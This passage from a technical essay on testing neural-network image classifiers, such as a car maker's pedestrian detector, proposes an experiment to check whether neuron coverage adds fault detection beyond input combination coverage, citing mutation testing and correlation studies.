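*A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) points out that a conventional test suite can execute all of a program's code without checking any output. Similarly, the car maker could cover all 53 pairs and every neuron without noticing that the detector had missed half the pedestrians.

The work needed to find the right answers depends on where the tests come from. A crew that stages a scene with a pedestrian 60 metres away in the rain already knows that somebody is in the road. If the tester instead picks photographs from a large unlabelled collection because they activate idle neurons, somebody has to label them. TEASMA can reduce this work by predicting whether a suite is good enough before anybody labels it, but the car maker still needs the labels to find out whether the detector passes.

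### The decisive experiment

The case for putting both measures into one score depends on whether adding neuron coverage to input coverage detects more faults at the same suite size. A fair experiment would start with a pool of realistic, labelled images described by named factors. From this pool, the researchers would build four kinds of suite, all of the same size:

- images chosen at random from the whole pool
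- images that cover the input combinations, chosen at random within each combination
- the same number of images for each combination, chosen to raise neuron coverage
- the same number for each combination, chosen because the network is least certain of its answers

The last three would have identical input coverage for every value of *t*, so any difference between them would come from how the researchers chose images within each combination. The suites based on uncertainty matter because that method did best at revealing failures in the nine-network comparison. If choosing by neuron coverage did better than choosing at random but worse than choosing by uncertainty, testers would have little reason to use it.

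Researchers should count distinct faults, such as mutants, rather than wrong answers, and exclude mutants that every suite or no suite detects, since these can't show a difference between the methods. They should set thresholds and choose layers in advance. They should also test several networks and kinds of data, because even thousands of suites for one network provide evidence about only that network.

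*Test Set Diameter* (2015), a paper on testing conventional software, offers a template. It plots the share of injected faults found against the size of the suite, compares the results with random selection and averages ten runs. On the program it tested, suites chosen for variety needed 45% fewer tests than random ones to reach 95% of the normalized fault coverage. A similar graph for neural networks would show whether neuron coverage helps only in small suites, where the choice of each test matters more.

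Even conventional testing has few comparisons of this kind. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) notes that mutation testing detected the most faults in early studies, but that those studies did not compare all the criteria in one setting.

For neural networks, the experiment by Aghababaeyan and colleagues came closest. They found a consistent but weak link between varied inputs and faults, with rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.39 in four of six pairings of networks and image sets. The results for white-box criteria were much less stable. On one digit-recognition network, the correlation between boundary coverage and faults was −0.30 for suites of 100 images and 0.32 for suites of 200. They tested each measure separately, so they did not find out whether neuron coverage adds anything once the inputs are varied.

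Pei and colleagues compared searches with and without neuron coverage, but they were generating new images and did not hold input coverage fixed. Kao and colleagues' program can already calculate IDC, neuron coverage and mutation scores for the same images, so the main work left for the decisive experiment would be describing the images by their factors and training the mutants.
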